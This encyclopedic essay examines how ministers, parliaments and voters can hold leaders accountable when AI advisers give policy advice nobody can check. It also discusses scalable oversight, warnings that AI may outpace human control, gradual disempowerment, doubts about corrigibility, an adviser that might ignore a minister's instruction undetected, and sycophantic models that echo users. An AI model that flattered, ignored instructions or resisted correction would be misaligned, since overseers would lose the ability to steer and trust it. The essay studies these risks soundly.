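# Political accountability when leaders cannot evaluate AI policy advice

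## What accountability requires, and how advice no one can check strains it

Political accountability means that people who hold public power answer for how they use it. Voters can remove a government at an election, and between elections a parliament can question ministers, criticise them in public and, in parliamentary systems, bring the government down. Leaders have always relied on experts such as generals, economists and epidemiologists, and accountability has still worked more or less well. Some leaders now consult AI systems too. If those systems come to give better policy advice than any human expert, and neither the leader, the civil service nor parliament can tell whether a given recommendation is sound, it becomes unclear what a hearing or an election would hold the leader accountable for.

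Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, such as dismissal, or informal, such as bad press. Accountability requires all of these parts. A minister who publishes a long report but takes no questions has been open, but has not yet been held to account. A committee that asks sharp questions but cannot judge the answers achieves little more accountability.

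The British House of Commons has such a forum in its Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair the other select committees and questions the prime minister at intervals. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from 23 March records a session with twelve members, one witness (Keir Starmer, then prime minister) and 107 numbered questions. The committee cannot dismiss a prime minister, but it can get an explanation from one in public, and the Commons and the voters, who do have that power, can use that explanation.

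In 2000 the political scientist Kaare Strøm described parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation from voters to members of parliament, then to a prime minister and cabinet, to the ministers in charge of departments, and finally to civil servants. Civil servants in turn take advice from specialists. Accountability runs back along the same chain, from civil servants to ministers, from ministers to parliament, and from MPs to voters. Each can pass on only the explanation they received, so if a civil servant cannot say why a recommendation is right, nobody further up the chain will be able to either.

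An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends policy to an official who keeps the formal power to decide. It sits at the far end of the chain and, unlike a human specialist in that position, has no career or reputation to lose, so any consequences must fall on a person. Its advice is superhuman if it is right more often than the best human experts on the question, whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. The capability gap is the difference in competence between the adviser and the people who must judge its advice.

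Suppose a bank fails on a Friday. The finance minister has until Sunday night, before the markets reopen, to decide whether the state will guarantee all of its deposits. A guarantee could cost taxpayers a great deal and encourage other banks to expect a rescue. Without one, customers with large balances will lose money, and customers of other banks may rush to withdraw theirs. The minister's AI adviser recommends the guarantee, based on a forecast that panic will otherwise bring down several more banks within days. Nobody in government can follow the model that produced the forecast. The minister signs the guarantee, and on Monday a parliamentary committee asks her why.

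### Four ways to check the bank recommendation

The minister, her officials and the committee can check the reasons for the recommendation, its source, the process that produced it, or its results. These checks require very different abilities, so a capability gap weakens some more than others.

Checking the reasons means working through the argument to see whether it holds. Of the four checks, it comes closest to what Bovens means by justification, because someone who has followed an argument can defend it in her own words. But the checker must be nearly as competent as the adviser. Officials could verify single facts in the forecast, such as the size of the bank's deposits or which other banks had lent to it, but not whether the model had weighted those facts properly. A plain-language explanation from the AI adviser would help less than it seems, because it could sound plausible while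 leaving out what drove the forecast, and the officials could not tell.

People who cannot judge an argument often judge its source. A patient chooses a surgeon by qualifications, by whether the surgeon stands to gain from operating, and by track record. Anyone can compare an adviser's past claims with what later happened, even if the adviser is far more capable than they are. This check works badly for the bank, though, because bank failures are rare, which leaves few comparable cases, and developers replace their models often enough that a good record may belong to a version no longer in use. An opposition party that distrusts the government's economist can also hire another of equal standing, but by definition no human adviser can match a superhuman AI.

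An auditor can examine the process without being able to produce the advice. The auditor can check who wrote the question that went to the AI adviser, whether the adviser had current deposit figures, whether anyone asked it for the best case against a guarantee, and whether officials kept the exchange. In Business Day, a South African newspaper, an attorney named Pinto who trains members of parliament on AI proposed a similar list for MPs: what problem a system is meant to solve, what information it relies on, whether anyone can explain and challenge its decisions, and who answers when it gets something wrong. Pinto compares this to budget oversight, which MPs manage without being chartered accountants, and reports that trainees start asking better questions within hours. Explaining a superhuman forecast would take more than AI literacy, but the questions about information and responsibility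 could still be answered. The answers cannot establish that the advice was right, because a flawed system can give a wrong answer even when a careful official asks a fair question and records the exchange accurately.

Results are the easiest thing to see but among the hardest to interpret. Everyone will know by the following weekend whether other banks have failed. If none has, the forecast may have been correct and the guarantee may have stopped a panic, or no panic may have been coming. Telling which would require knowing what would have happened had the minister refused, and nobody can observe that. The committee also meets on Monday, long before anyone knows what the guarantee has cost.

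The minister can therefore tell the committee where the advice came from, how her officials obtained it and, later, what followed. But Bovens's definition also requires her to justify her decision, and she can explain why a guarantee was better than the alternative only by citing the adviser.

### Deference, and attempts to supervise a more capable adviser

Deference means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without judging its merits for oneself. It can be a reasoned choice rather than a lazy one. Suppose the AI adviser picks the better of two options nine times in ten, the minister six times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Over a hundred decisions, they would on average disagree on 42. The adviser would be right in 36 of those cases and the minister in 6. So when they disagree, the adviser is six times as likely to be right, and the minister does better to defer.

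That arithmetic depends on knowing the nine-in-ten figure, and for bank panics nobody knows it. But if the figure were known, a conscientious minister would defer to the adviser, and her honest answer to the committee would be that the adviser is usually right. Some writers see such deference as a step towards gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over states, economies and culture as AI replaces them in running these. Others expect institutions to find ways to check the advice.

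Technical researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they study methods by which weaker judges, human or machine, try to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the bank case, officials might use a separate AI system to look for errors in the forecast, or break the forecast into pieces small enough for an economist to verify one at a time. Either method would reduce what the minister has to take on trust, but she would still have to trust the second system or trust that the verified pieces combine into a sound forecast.

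The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI for the British government. In a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026, its directors wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were writing about safety techniques in general, not policy advice, but they described the same difficulty in checking AI's work inside AI companies. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, the directors expect that once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to hand the reviewing to other AI systems, and that errors missed at that stage could carry over into the next generation of models.

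### How good AI policy advice is in late 2026

AI systems now lead human specialists in some areas of mathematics and on some cyber tasks. In both fields, a checker can usually tell whether an answer was right by seeing whether the proof holds or the intruder got into the server. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, as of February 2026, that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in the institute's estimate three months earlier. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted, though the institute describes its set of tasks as narrow and is unsure whether the pace has changed for good.

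None of this tests policy judgement, so superhuman policy advice is, for now, an assumption about where the technology is going. The institute's broader *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers evaluations since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, and skill at those tasks is no evidence that a system would advise a finance minister better than her best officials would. Showing that would require a long run of real decisions, with the AI system's advice and the leading experts' advice both written down beforehand, and an agreed way of judging who had been right. The last requirement is difficult to meet for the same reason that the bank's results are hard to interpret.

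There are reasons to take the assumption seriously. The November letter, as summarised by Inc. Russia, used the AI companies' own figures. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing nearly six eight-hour days' worth of AI work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Research is more open-ended than breaking into a server, so these figures are slightly better evidence of judgement. But much of the data comes from the developers' internal estimates, which outsiders often cannot verify. The letter also listed several things that could slow progress. One was that AI systems cannot interpret ambiguous results on their own, something a minister's adviser would have to do every day.

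### Leaders who already use AI, or relay what they cannot test

In the best-known case of a head of government consulting a chatbot, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used AI tools quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion" (Thanh Danh 2025, *AI in government?*). He asked them, for example, what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a researcher on responsible AI, was among the critics quoted in PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, which takes its title from her objection.

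The capability gap in this case was small or absent. Kristersson's staff could have checked any answer ChatGPT gave him in 2025. But outsiders could not examine the process, because only he knew what he had asked and what he had done with the replies. Sweden's later restrictions did not change that. From 26 October 2026 the Government Offices, which include the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers, according to bzh.life's *У Швеції заблокували ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп'ютерах урядовців*. Главком's *Швеція закрила урядовцям популярні ШІ-чати* reports that the motive was data protection and that staff can still use both systems through an internal platform.

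Swedish MPs have been less forthcoming about using AI than Kristersson. Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026) reported that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University found traces of AI writing in nearly a tenth of the motions members submitted over the last parliamentary year, up from a handful four years earlier. Delaryd (2026), in *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI*, puts the number at around 300. No member had disclosed using it. People can check the source of advice without any expertise, but only if someone discloses it.

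Irish government departments told the *Irish Examiner* in August 2026 that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists (Hosford 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions*). The rule requires a person to write the explanations officials give, but does not address whether AI shaped the decisions they explain.

In South Africa, checking exposed a flawed draft AI policy, but only after the cabinet had approved it. The cabinet approved the draft on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April (Nozulela, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*, 2026). Journalists then found that some of the academic articles in its reference list did not exist. Pinto writes in Business Day that at least six of the 67 citations were invented, some of them attributed to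 real journals. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April in a statement on X (Fasken, *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, 2026). He said someone had probably included AI-generated citations "without proper verification" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026).

Most of Bovens's elements of accountability are present. Malatsi, the minister, explained himself and promised steps against those responsible, and the chair of parliament's communications committee was among the first to call for withdrawal. But this happened only after two rounds of cabinet approval had missed an error that anyone with access to a library catalogue could find. The journalists also established only that some of the cited articles did not exist, and a draft with 67 genuine references could still have been bad policy. A much more capable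 AI adviser would presumably not invent its sources. That would be an improvement, but it would also remove the easiest sign to spot that nobody had read the advice properly.

The British case involves human advisers and resembles the bank more closely than any of the other cases do. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, read to the Liaison Committee from a letter that AISI's directors had sent him over the weekend. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* gives the central passage, in which the directors say they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham told the MPs that the world was at a tipping point. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published the same day, names Henry de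 Zoete and Nate Burnikell as its authors.

Burnham could vouch for the source, but neither he nor the committee chairs in front of him could test the judgement. He had looked for other opinions. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that on the Saturday he pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research. But Anthropic had supplied some of the figures on which the letter rested, so its chief executive was hardly an independent check. The overlap between sources of advice had been closer still under Starmer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* identifies Jade Leung as both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. Ministers have described the institute's role as purely scientific. In 2025, Kyle said in *Remarks made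 by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". That division of labour is sensible, and it means that politicians have to answer for conclusions the scientists reached.

The scientists depend on companies for access to models. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

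This case still differs from the bank's. Other human experts can read the four-page letter and dispute it, and its authors stated their uncertainty. MPs can also, in principle, question the authors, which they could not usefully do with an AI adviser. In practice, even arranging a meeting took time. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to complain that its July request to meet the institute, for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, had gone unconfirmed until that week.

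## The view that following uncheckable advice makes elections ineffective

Voters who disliked the bank guarantee could still remove the finance minister's government. Some writers think that voters could keep this power in full but that it could stop mattering much. Parliament would still sit, ministers would still sign laws and citizens would still vote, but the substance of policy would come from AI systems that neither voters nor ministers could steer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

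### How votes and taxes could both lose their hold

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens have explicit control, through voting and consultation, and partly because they have implicit control. States have always needed people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and even tax collection depends on most people complying without coercion. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections, although elections are more visible.

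Proponents of this view cite historical evidence. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive partly because rulers needed their subjects' money and service. Rentier states, which live largely on oil revenue or other outside income, need little from their people and tend to answer to them less. The comparison is only suggestive. Norway grew rich on oil from the 1970s and stayed a democracy, but it was already a democracy and kept taxing its citizens heavily, which also fits the theory.

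AI could weaken implicit control in several ways. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would draw their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to educate people or keep them content. Automated police forces and armies would remove the chance that officers refuse an order. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most law, people might need AI to find out what their rights were. Sharing the profits would not restore the balance, because citizens would rely on state payments from a government that no longer depended on them.

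People's explicit control over government weakens when politicians rely on AI advice. Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome they call relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer and safer, with better public services, but have less and less influence over their government. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Officials who want to review the answers may need more AI to do it.

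In the bank case, suppose the opposition campaigns against the guarantee, wins the election and appoints its own finance minister. A year later another bank fails, and the same AI adviser recommends another guarantee. The new minister cannot check the forecast either, and she has the same reason to defer as her predecessor had. She signs the guarantee, so the election has not changed the decision.

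One reply is that elections would still settle the aims of policy, which are a large part of what people vote about. Parties want different things, so the new minister could tell the adviser to put taxpayers ahead of depositors, and it might then recommend against the guarantee. But she could not confirm that the adviser had followed her instruction. If it recommended the guarantee anyway, she could not tell whether a guarantee was best for taxpayers too or the adviser had ignored her.

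On this view, a leader who follows AI advice they cannot check loses control along with the voters. This differs from the common fear that a leader will use AI to escape accountability to voters, in which the government gains control at the people's expense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voters as aligning a government with their goals by making it lose office if it takes certain actions.

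Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives, including competition between states, would be enough to cause this even if no AI system sought power. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The argument's claims about taxes and advice could come true at different times. The tax part requires AI to do most of a country's work, which is far from the case in 2026. The advice part requires only that AI policy advice becomes good enough that politicians seldom depart from it. A government in that position would still need its citizens' taxes and labour, so they could restrain it by striking, protesting or refusing to cooperate. These are blunt methods, though, and would do little about a decision on bank deposits that nobody could show to be wrong. Nobody has measured how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators, such as the complexity of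 legislation and the role of AI in forming policy, but their case so far rests on reasoning and analogy.

### Emperors who signed what others had prepared

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes three cases from imperial China in which rulers kept the right to decide but lost the ability to govern. Emperors could not read every report from a large territory, so they relied on people who filtered and drafted for them.

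In the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and Zhao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. After that, the emperor could still give orders, but no one would tell him the truth. Tang emperors wanted a faster way to send military orders than the civil service offered, so they used palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Niu uses the Ming court to illustrate the power of whoever prepares the draft, since approving a polished document is easier than reconstructing the facts behind it.

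Niu sees the same functions in AI systems that retrieve documents, rank them and write the first draft of a memo. The deer also has a counterpart, because many models are trained on human ratings and tend to agree with what a user already believes. On this account, a leader may lose control well before the advice becomes superhuman, because she judges only what reaches her.

Niu also found, in data for 2016 to 2024, that countries with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu reads this as consistent with governments resolving failures internally, before the public hears of them. If so, voters would have less to punish. But capable governments may have fewer failures in the first place, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe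 and does not claim to have measured how safe the systems are.

The Chinese rulers also lacked much of what a modern minister has, including an opposition party and a free press that could have pointed out that the supposed horse was a deer. Their cases show how a ruler with one channel of information can lose control of it, but they are weaker evidence about governments that have several.

### Rost's six tests

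In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that the problem goes beyond any particular institution because theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Theorists never had to state this assumption because every government so far has consisted of people. John Rawls, for example, required governments to justify their power with reasons all citizens can assess. Other theories require citizens to contest decisions or, in Joseph Raz's account of authority, to judge a record.

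To test this view, Rost imagines an AI system with binding authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. He assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. He applies six tests, most drawn from political theory.

| Test | What it asks | What goes wrong when the capability gap is very large | Rost's classification |
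|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the authority justify its decisions in terms citizens can assess? | Citizens could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it disclose its reasons, answer questions and face consequences? | Overseers cannot evaluate the answers | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system able to resist | Depends on technical progress |
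| Non-domination | Can people contest and restrain its power? | A formal right to override it may be unusable in practice | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | It outperforms them almost everywhere, so its remit keeps growing | Structural, better design may help |
| Resilience | Can government cope if it fails? | Everything depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |

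The four structural failures would appear in any version of the arrangement, but two of them look like problems constitutional designers already know how to approach. Courts or an independent reviewer could enforce the limits of the system's mandate, which would help with subsidiarity, and several systems checking one another would be more resilient than one. The limits would still be hard to maintain, because legislatures that saw the system do well in one area would have good reason to give it another, and in a crisis it might exceed its powers and win approval afterwards. Even if each step were lawful and democratic, lower levels of government would end up with little to decide.

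Rost knows of no such repair for legitimacy and non-domination. He distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems may solve the problem of hidden reasoning, but they would not make reasoning that exceeds human abilities intelligible. By contrast, although a judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, a diligent enough reader can finish it and disagree.

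Rost's most useful point for political accountability is that the tests also fail together. A central bank may say little about how it reached a decision, but it still has to testify before legislators, whose staff economists can help them assess whether it is meeting its inflation target. Politicians can also replace its leaders when their terms end. If one check is weak, the others still work. With an AI system, citizens need to understand the reasoning to accept it, legislators need to understand it to question it, and anyone who wants to contest it needs to know what is wrong with it. All of them need to evaluate the system independently, and a very large capability gap prevents them all from doing so at once. Rost therefore cautions that accountability may fail more deeply than labels in his own classification, such as "depends on technical progress", suggest.

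Rost anticipates the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler. He answers, fairly, that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, while the algorithmic sentencing tools used in American courts partly fail on legitimacy. But his definition of the gap raises another difficulty. He calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer judge well enough to keep the usual checks working, so the checks fail beyond that point almost by definition. His contribution is an account of which checks share this weakness and which might be repairable. Whether any AI policy adviser will open up a gap that large is an empirical question.

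### Arguments about rulers, applied to advisers

Unlike the finance minister's adviser, Rost's imaginary system has the power to decide. The older arguments Rost draws on are also about rulers, so each needs checking before it is applied to an adviser.

In *On Democracy* (1998), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against guardianship, the idea, dating back to Plato, that a wise and public-spirited elite should govern. People sensibly rely on doctors, he wrote, but a patient still decides whether to have the treatment, whereas guardians would make the final decision and enforce it on everyone. He also argued that choosing policies means trading one good end against another, which no science can settle. Even where people agree on the end, he doubted that any group had expert answers about the means. Guardians would also need to resist the temptations of power indefinitely, and someone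 would have to select them and be able to dismiss them.

Rost points out that superhuman AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human elite could have, so Dahl's case would have to rest on his other arguments. Several of these are weaker against an adviser. Dahl wanted experts "on tap, not on top", and an AI adviser is formally on tap. His point about trade-offs still applies, because a recommendation to guarantee the deposits already implies a view of how much public money their safety is worth. An adviser could partly meet this objection by setting out the options and their likely consequences and leaving the minister to weigh them. The point about corruption applies more to the company that built the adviser than to the adviser itself.

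Dahl also asked how people can be responsible for decisions they cannot control. He was thinking of citizens under undemocratic rule, but the question applies to a minister who approves advice she cannot assess. He considered reliance on experts a serious problem for democracy and said democrats would be foolish to ignore it, but he said he would have to set it aside in that book.

The American philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge confers authority. Someone may know better than everyone else what should happen and still have no right to make the others do it. This is a strong argument against an AI ruler, but not against an adviser, who claims no such right. It also supports the minister, whose authority never rested on knowing more than her advisers. Rost illustrates the difference between advising and deciding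 with COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it, with warnings about its limitations, but not to let it determine a sentence. Judges can keep to this limit because they can form their own view, and Rost questions whether they could keep to it with a far more capable system.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated if they live under a power that could interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not it ever does. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would dominate its subjects if they could not effectively contest its decisions. The argument applies to an AI adviser only to the extent that a minister cannot realistically reject its advice. If she cannot, whoever controls the adviser has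 power over the public that voters never granted and cannot easily take back.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that advising can become ruling. They discuss AI that summarises public opinion, which they welcome as an aid to discussion but reject as a substitute for voting. They write that legitimate authority is conditional because people can withdraw it. In their view, this condition would no longer hold if people regarded an AI system as superintelligent, even if it only influenced decisions, since nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement.

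In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) favours weighing an authoritative AI's output alongside one's own reasons over letting it replace them, partly because weighing keeps people engaged and maintains their skills. A minister who weighs the advice has at least made a judgement she can describe to a committee. In the earlier arithmetic, though, weighing would not change her decisions, because she would still side with the adviser in every disagreement. It makes a difference only when she knows something the adviser does not or has reason to doubt the adviser's reliability.

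### Whether legislators ever understood their experts

A sceptic can answer that politicians have never understood the experts they depend on, and democracy has carried on. Rusbridger's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* gives two examples as grounds for pessimism. In 2008 few British MPs understood the financial derivatives behind the crash. In 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies, most lawmakers in both countries turned out to understand little about what the agencies collected or what it revealed. These examples also support the sceptic. Within two years of the crash, voters in Britain and the United States had removed the governing party.

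The worry is older than either case. Levine, in *the rise of an expert class and its implications for democracy*, dates the outlines of the debate to 1910 and describes the columnist Walter Lippmann's view that citizens could at most occasionally judge a government of experts. Dahl, in an early essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), thought it hardly debatable that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy, where secrecy had left control to a few people.

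A partial answer is that legislators control officials without understanding everything they do. They set rules, require records and allow people to challenge decisions. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes how this makes delegated action visible enough to contest. Applied to AI advice, these methods amount to auditing the process, which has the limit already seen in the bank case.

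The better-known reply is that human experts can be cross-examined by others of equal skill. This is a good reply, but the two cases only partly support it. Rusbridger says that in 2008 almost all the expertise was inside the firms, and that only people within the intelligence agencies truly understood bulk surveillance. The claim about finance is overstated. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had skill equal to that of the firms' experts, and he warned in 2005 that financial innovation was adding to the risk of a crisis. Prominent economists in his audience dismissed the warning, and it made little difference.

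Outsiders could not judge secret surveillance programmes because they lacked access to them. Once the programmes were public, a US oversight board examined the bulk collection of phone records and reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended it the following year. Disclosure was enough because the people reading the documents were as capable as those who had written them. Advice from a superhuman AI would differ from earlier cases because a government could publish every record it had and still find no one able to say whether the reasoning was sound.

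How much that matters depends on whether a questioner needs to know as much as the expert. Barristers cross-examine scientists who know far more than they do, and sometimes find a contradiction or an unstated assumption. Human experts could question a more capable AI adviser in the same way, although it would make fewer such mistakes as it improved.

Even without AI, expert scrutiny has often come too late to help voters. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the financial crisis, reported in January 2011. By then Americans had voted in two national elections knowing the results but having no official account of the causes.

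## The view that leaders can be judged by results alone

On one long-standing view of elections, voters hold a government accountable by seeing how things go and deciding whether to keep it. Americans who voted in 2008 and 2010 knew what the financial crisis had done to their jobs, houses and savings, and on this view they needed to know nothing else. A finance minister who cannot explain her AI adviser's forecast would then be no less accountable than one who can, because voters would not judge her reasoning.

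This view uses a less demanding idea of accountability than Bovens's. In his 1999 chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, James Fearon calls one person accountable to another if both understand that the first must act in some way on the second's behalf, and the second can reward or punish the first for it. Neither condition requires an explanation. A minister who can only cite her adviser falls short on Bovens's definition, but on Fearon's she is accountable as long as voters can remove her.

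### Elections as verdicts on performance

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave a stark version of this view in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He had a low opinion of how ordinary citizens reason about politics, but thought democracy could work anyway because he saw it as a method of choosing leaders, in which politicians compete for votes and the winners govern. He thought voters should not interfere between elections, even by bombarding their representatives with letters and telegrams. On his account, voters control leaders almost entirely by refusing to re-elect them. His account is less helpful on whether they refuse at the right times, since he also thought them poor judges of their own long-run interests.

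V. O. Key, an American political scientist, had more confidence in voters. In *The Responsible Electorate* (1966) he argued that "voters are not fools", and that they approve or disapprove of what a government has done but have little say over what it does next. He thought politicians who expect that judgement will work hard and use their initiative when something unexpected happens. This matters for the bank because no party's manifesto would have covered a failure on a Friday night.

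Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) explained how little information such voting requires. People can feel the effects of a government's economic policy without knowing what the policy was, much as a homeowner can sack a roofer over a leak without knowing about roofing. Fiorina also saw that a voter who looks back may be rewarding or punishing the government, as Key argued, or using its record to predict how it would govern next.

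In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave a reason why people should accept decisions they cannot understand, which he called the service conception of authority. The normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will probably do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. For example, most savers want their money to be safe, and they will do better under a competent bank regulator than by inspecting balance sheets. The directives should be based on people's own reasons, and once issued they replace those reasons when people decide what to do. People do not need to understand the regulator's reasoning for its authority to be justified.

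Raz was writing about those who give orders, and an AI adviser only recommends. The test still applies to the minister, who has her own reasons to protect depositors and taxpayers and may serve both better by following the adviser. Raz did not expect blind obedience. He distinguished large mistakes from clear ones, using the example of a long sum. If only one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone redoes the addition. Similarly, a minister could reject a forecast with an obvious error but miss a much bigger one that was harder to see.

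The argument's weak point is that it needs evidence that people do better by following the adviser, which an adviser with hardly any track record on bank panics cannot provide. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and people disagree about how much of politics falls under that exception.

### The threat of removal

Economists have worked out in more detail how voters could control politicians whose work they do not follow. In *The Control of Politicians* (1973), Robert Barro modeled a self-interested officeholder. Everyone else agrees on how much the government should spend, but he gains from spending more, because he can overpay contractors and get some of the money back as campaign contributions, lecture fees or a future job. Voters re-elect him only if he keeps spending closer to the level they want. Barro found that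 this reduces the overspending but does not eliminate it, even when plenty of others are willing to replace him.

In Barro's model, voters can see what the officeholder did. In John Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), they see only how well off they are, which makes the model much closer to the bank case. Their welfare depends on the incumbent's effort multiplied by luck, and the incumbent sees the luck before deciding how much effort to make. Voters set a standard and re-elect any incumbent who meets it. When conditions are good, he does just enough to meet the standard. When they are so bad that meeting it would take more effort than the office is worth to him, he does nothing and accepts defeat. Voters therefore need a standard that is not so high that he gives up too often, nor so low that he can meet it with little effort. In Ferejohn's simplest example,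 where every level of luck is equally likely, the incumbent gives up half the time.

All the politicians in Ferejohn's model are identical, so voters lose nothing by replacing one with another, which makes their threat to remove him credible. Promises have no effect, because nobody can be held to them after the election, and a minister's explanation of her reasons would have no effect either. Voters have less control in a two-party system, because the losing party can expect to return to office before long. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment of the same title, found a mistake in Ferejohn's solution. Voters get more effort early on if their standard becomes more lenient over time, whereas he had concluded that they should hold every government to the same standard.

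Ferejohn also found that voters lose control of the incumbent if each cares only about his or her own share of the benefits. The incumbent can then satisfy whichever bare majority demands the least. The voters left out lower their demands to get in, others lower theirs further, and in the end nobody demands anything and the incumbent does no work. Voters regain control if they agree to judge the government by a common measure, such as how the whole economy is doing.

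### Results as evidence about leaders

Fearon's chapter considers what happens when some politicians are more able or more public-spirited than others. A good result is then some evidence that the incumbent is a good leader, and voters can use it to choose. But this can weaken the threat of removal, because voters who think the incumbent even slightly better than the challenger will want to keep her, even if they had firmly intended to punish her for a bad year. Removing poor performers can both punish and select if the good politicians are the ones who would work hard without any threat.

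A voter can learn little from one result about whether her leader is careful. Suppose careful leaders get good results 70% of the time and careless ones 60%, and a new leader is equally likely to be either. Among 100 leaders of each kind, 130 would get a good result, and 70 of those would be careful. So one good result raises the voter's belief that her leader is careful from 50% to about 54%. Of the 70 leaders who would get a bad result, 30 would be careful, so a bad result lowers her belief to about 43%. Seven good results out of ten raise it only to 55%. She would need about 70 good results out of 100 to be 90% sure.

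Small updates can still be useful. A voter could keep every leader after a good result and otherwise pick a new one at random from the same mixed pool. Over many elections, she would have a careful leader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if she always chose at random. She would not need to understand any of the decisions, but she would need to recognise a good result, and field studies give some reason to doubt that voters can.

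In the sanctioning model, the same ten-point difference gives leaders an incentive to take care. If any leader can choose to take care, and voters re-elect those who get good results, taking care raises the chance of re-election from 60% to 70%. A leader will take care if another term is worth more to her than ten times the burden of doing so.

### When watching a decision makes it worse

Defenders of judging by results can even argue that knowing more sometimes hurts voters. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014) concludes that better informed or more rational voters are not clearly better off, because politicians adapt to what voters know.

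The economist Andrea Prat (2005), in *The wrong kind of transparency*, found a case in which an employer is worse off seeing an expert's actions as well as their consequences. In his model, the expert wants to look able. When the employer watches the actions, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private information and do whatever people expect an able expert to do. The decision is then less likely to be right, and the expert's ability is harder to judge afterwards. Prat thought this might help explain why mutual funds had systematically done better than pension funds, whose clients tend to watch their managers more closely.

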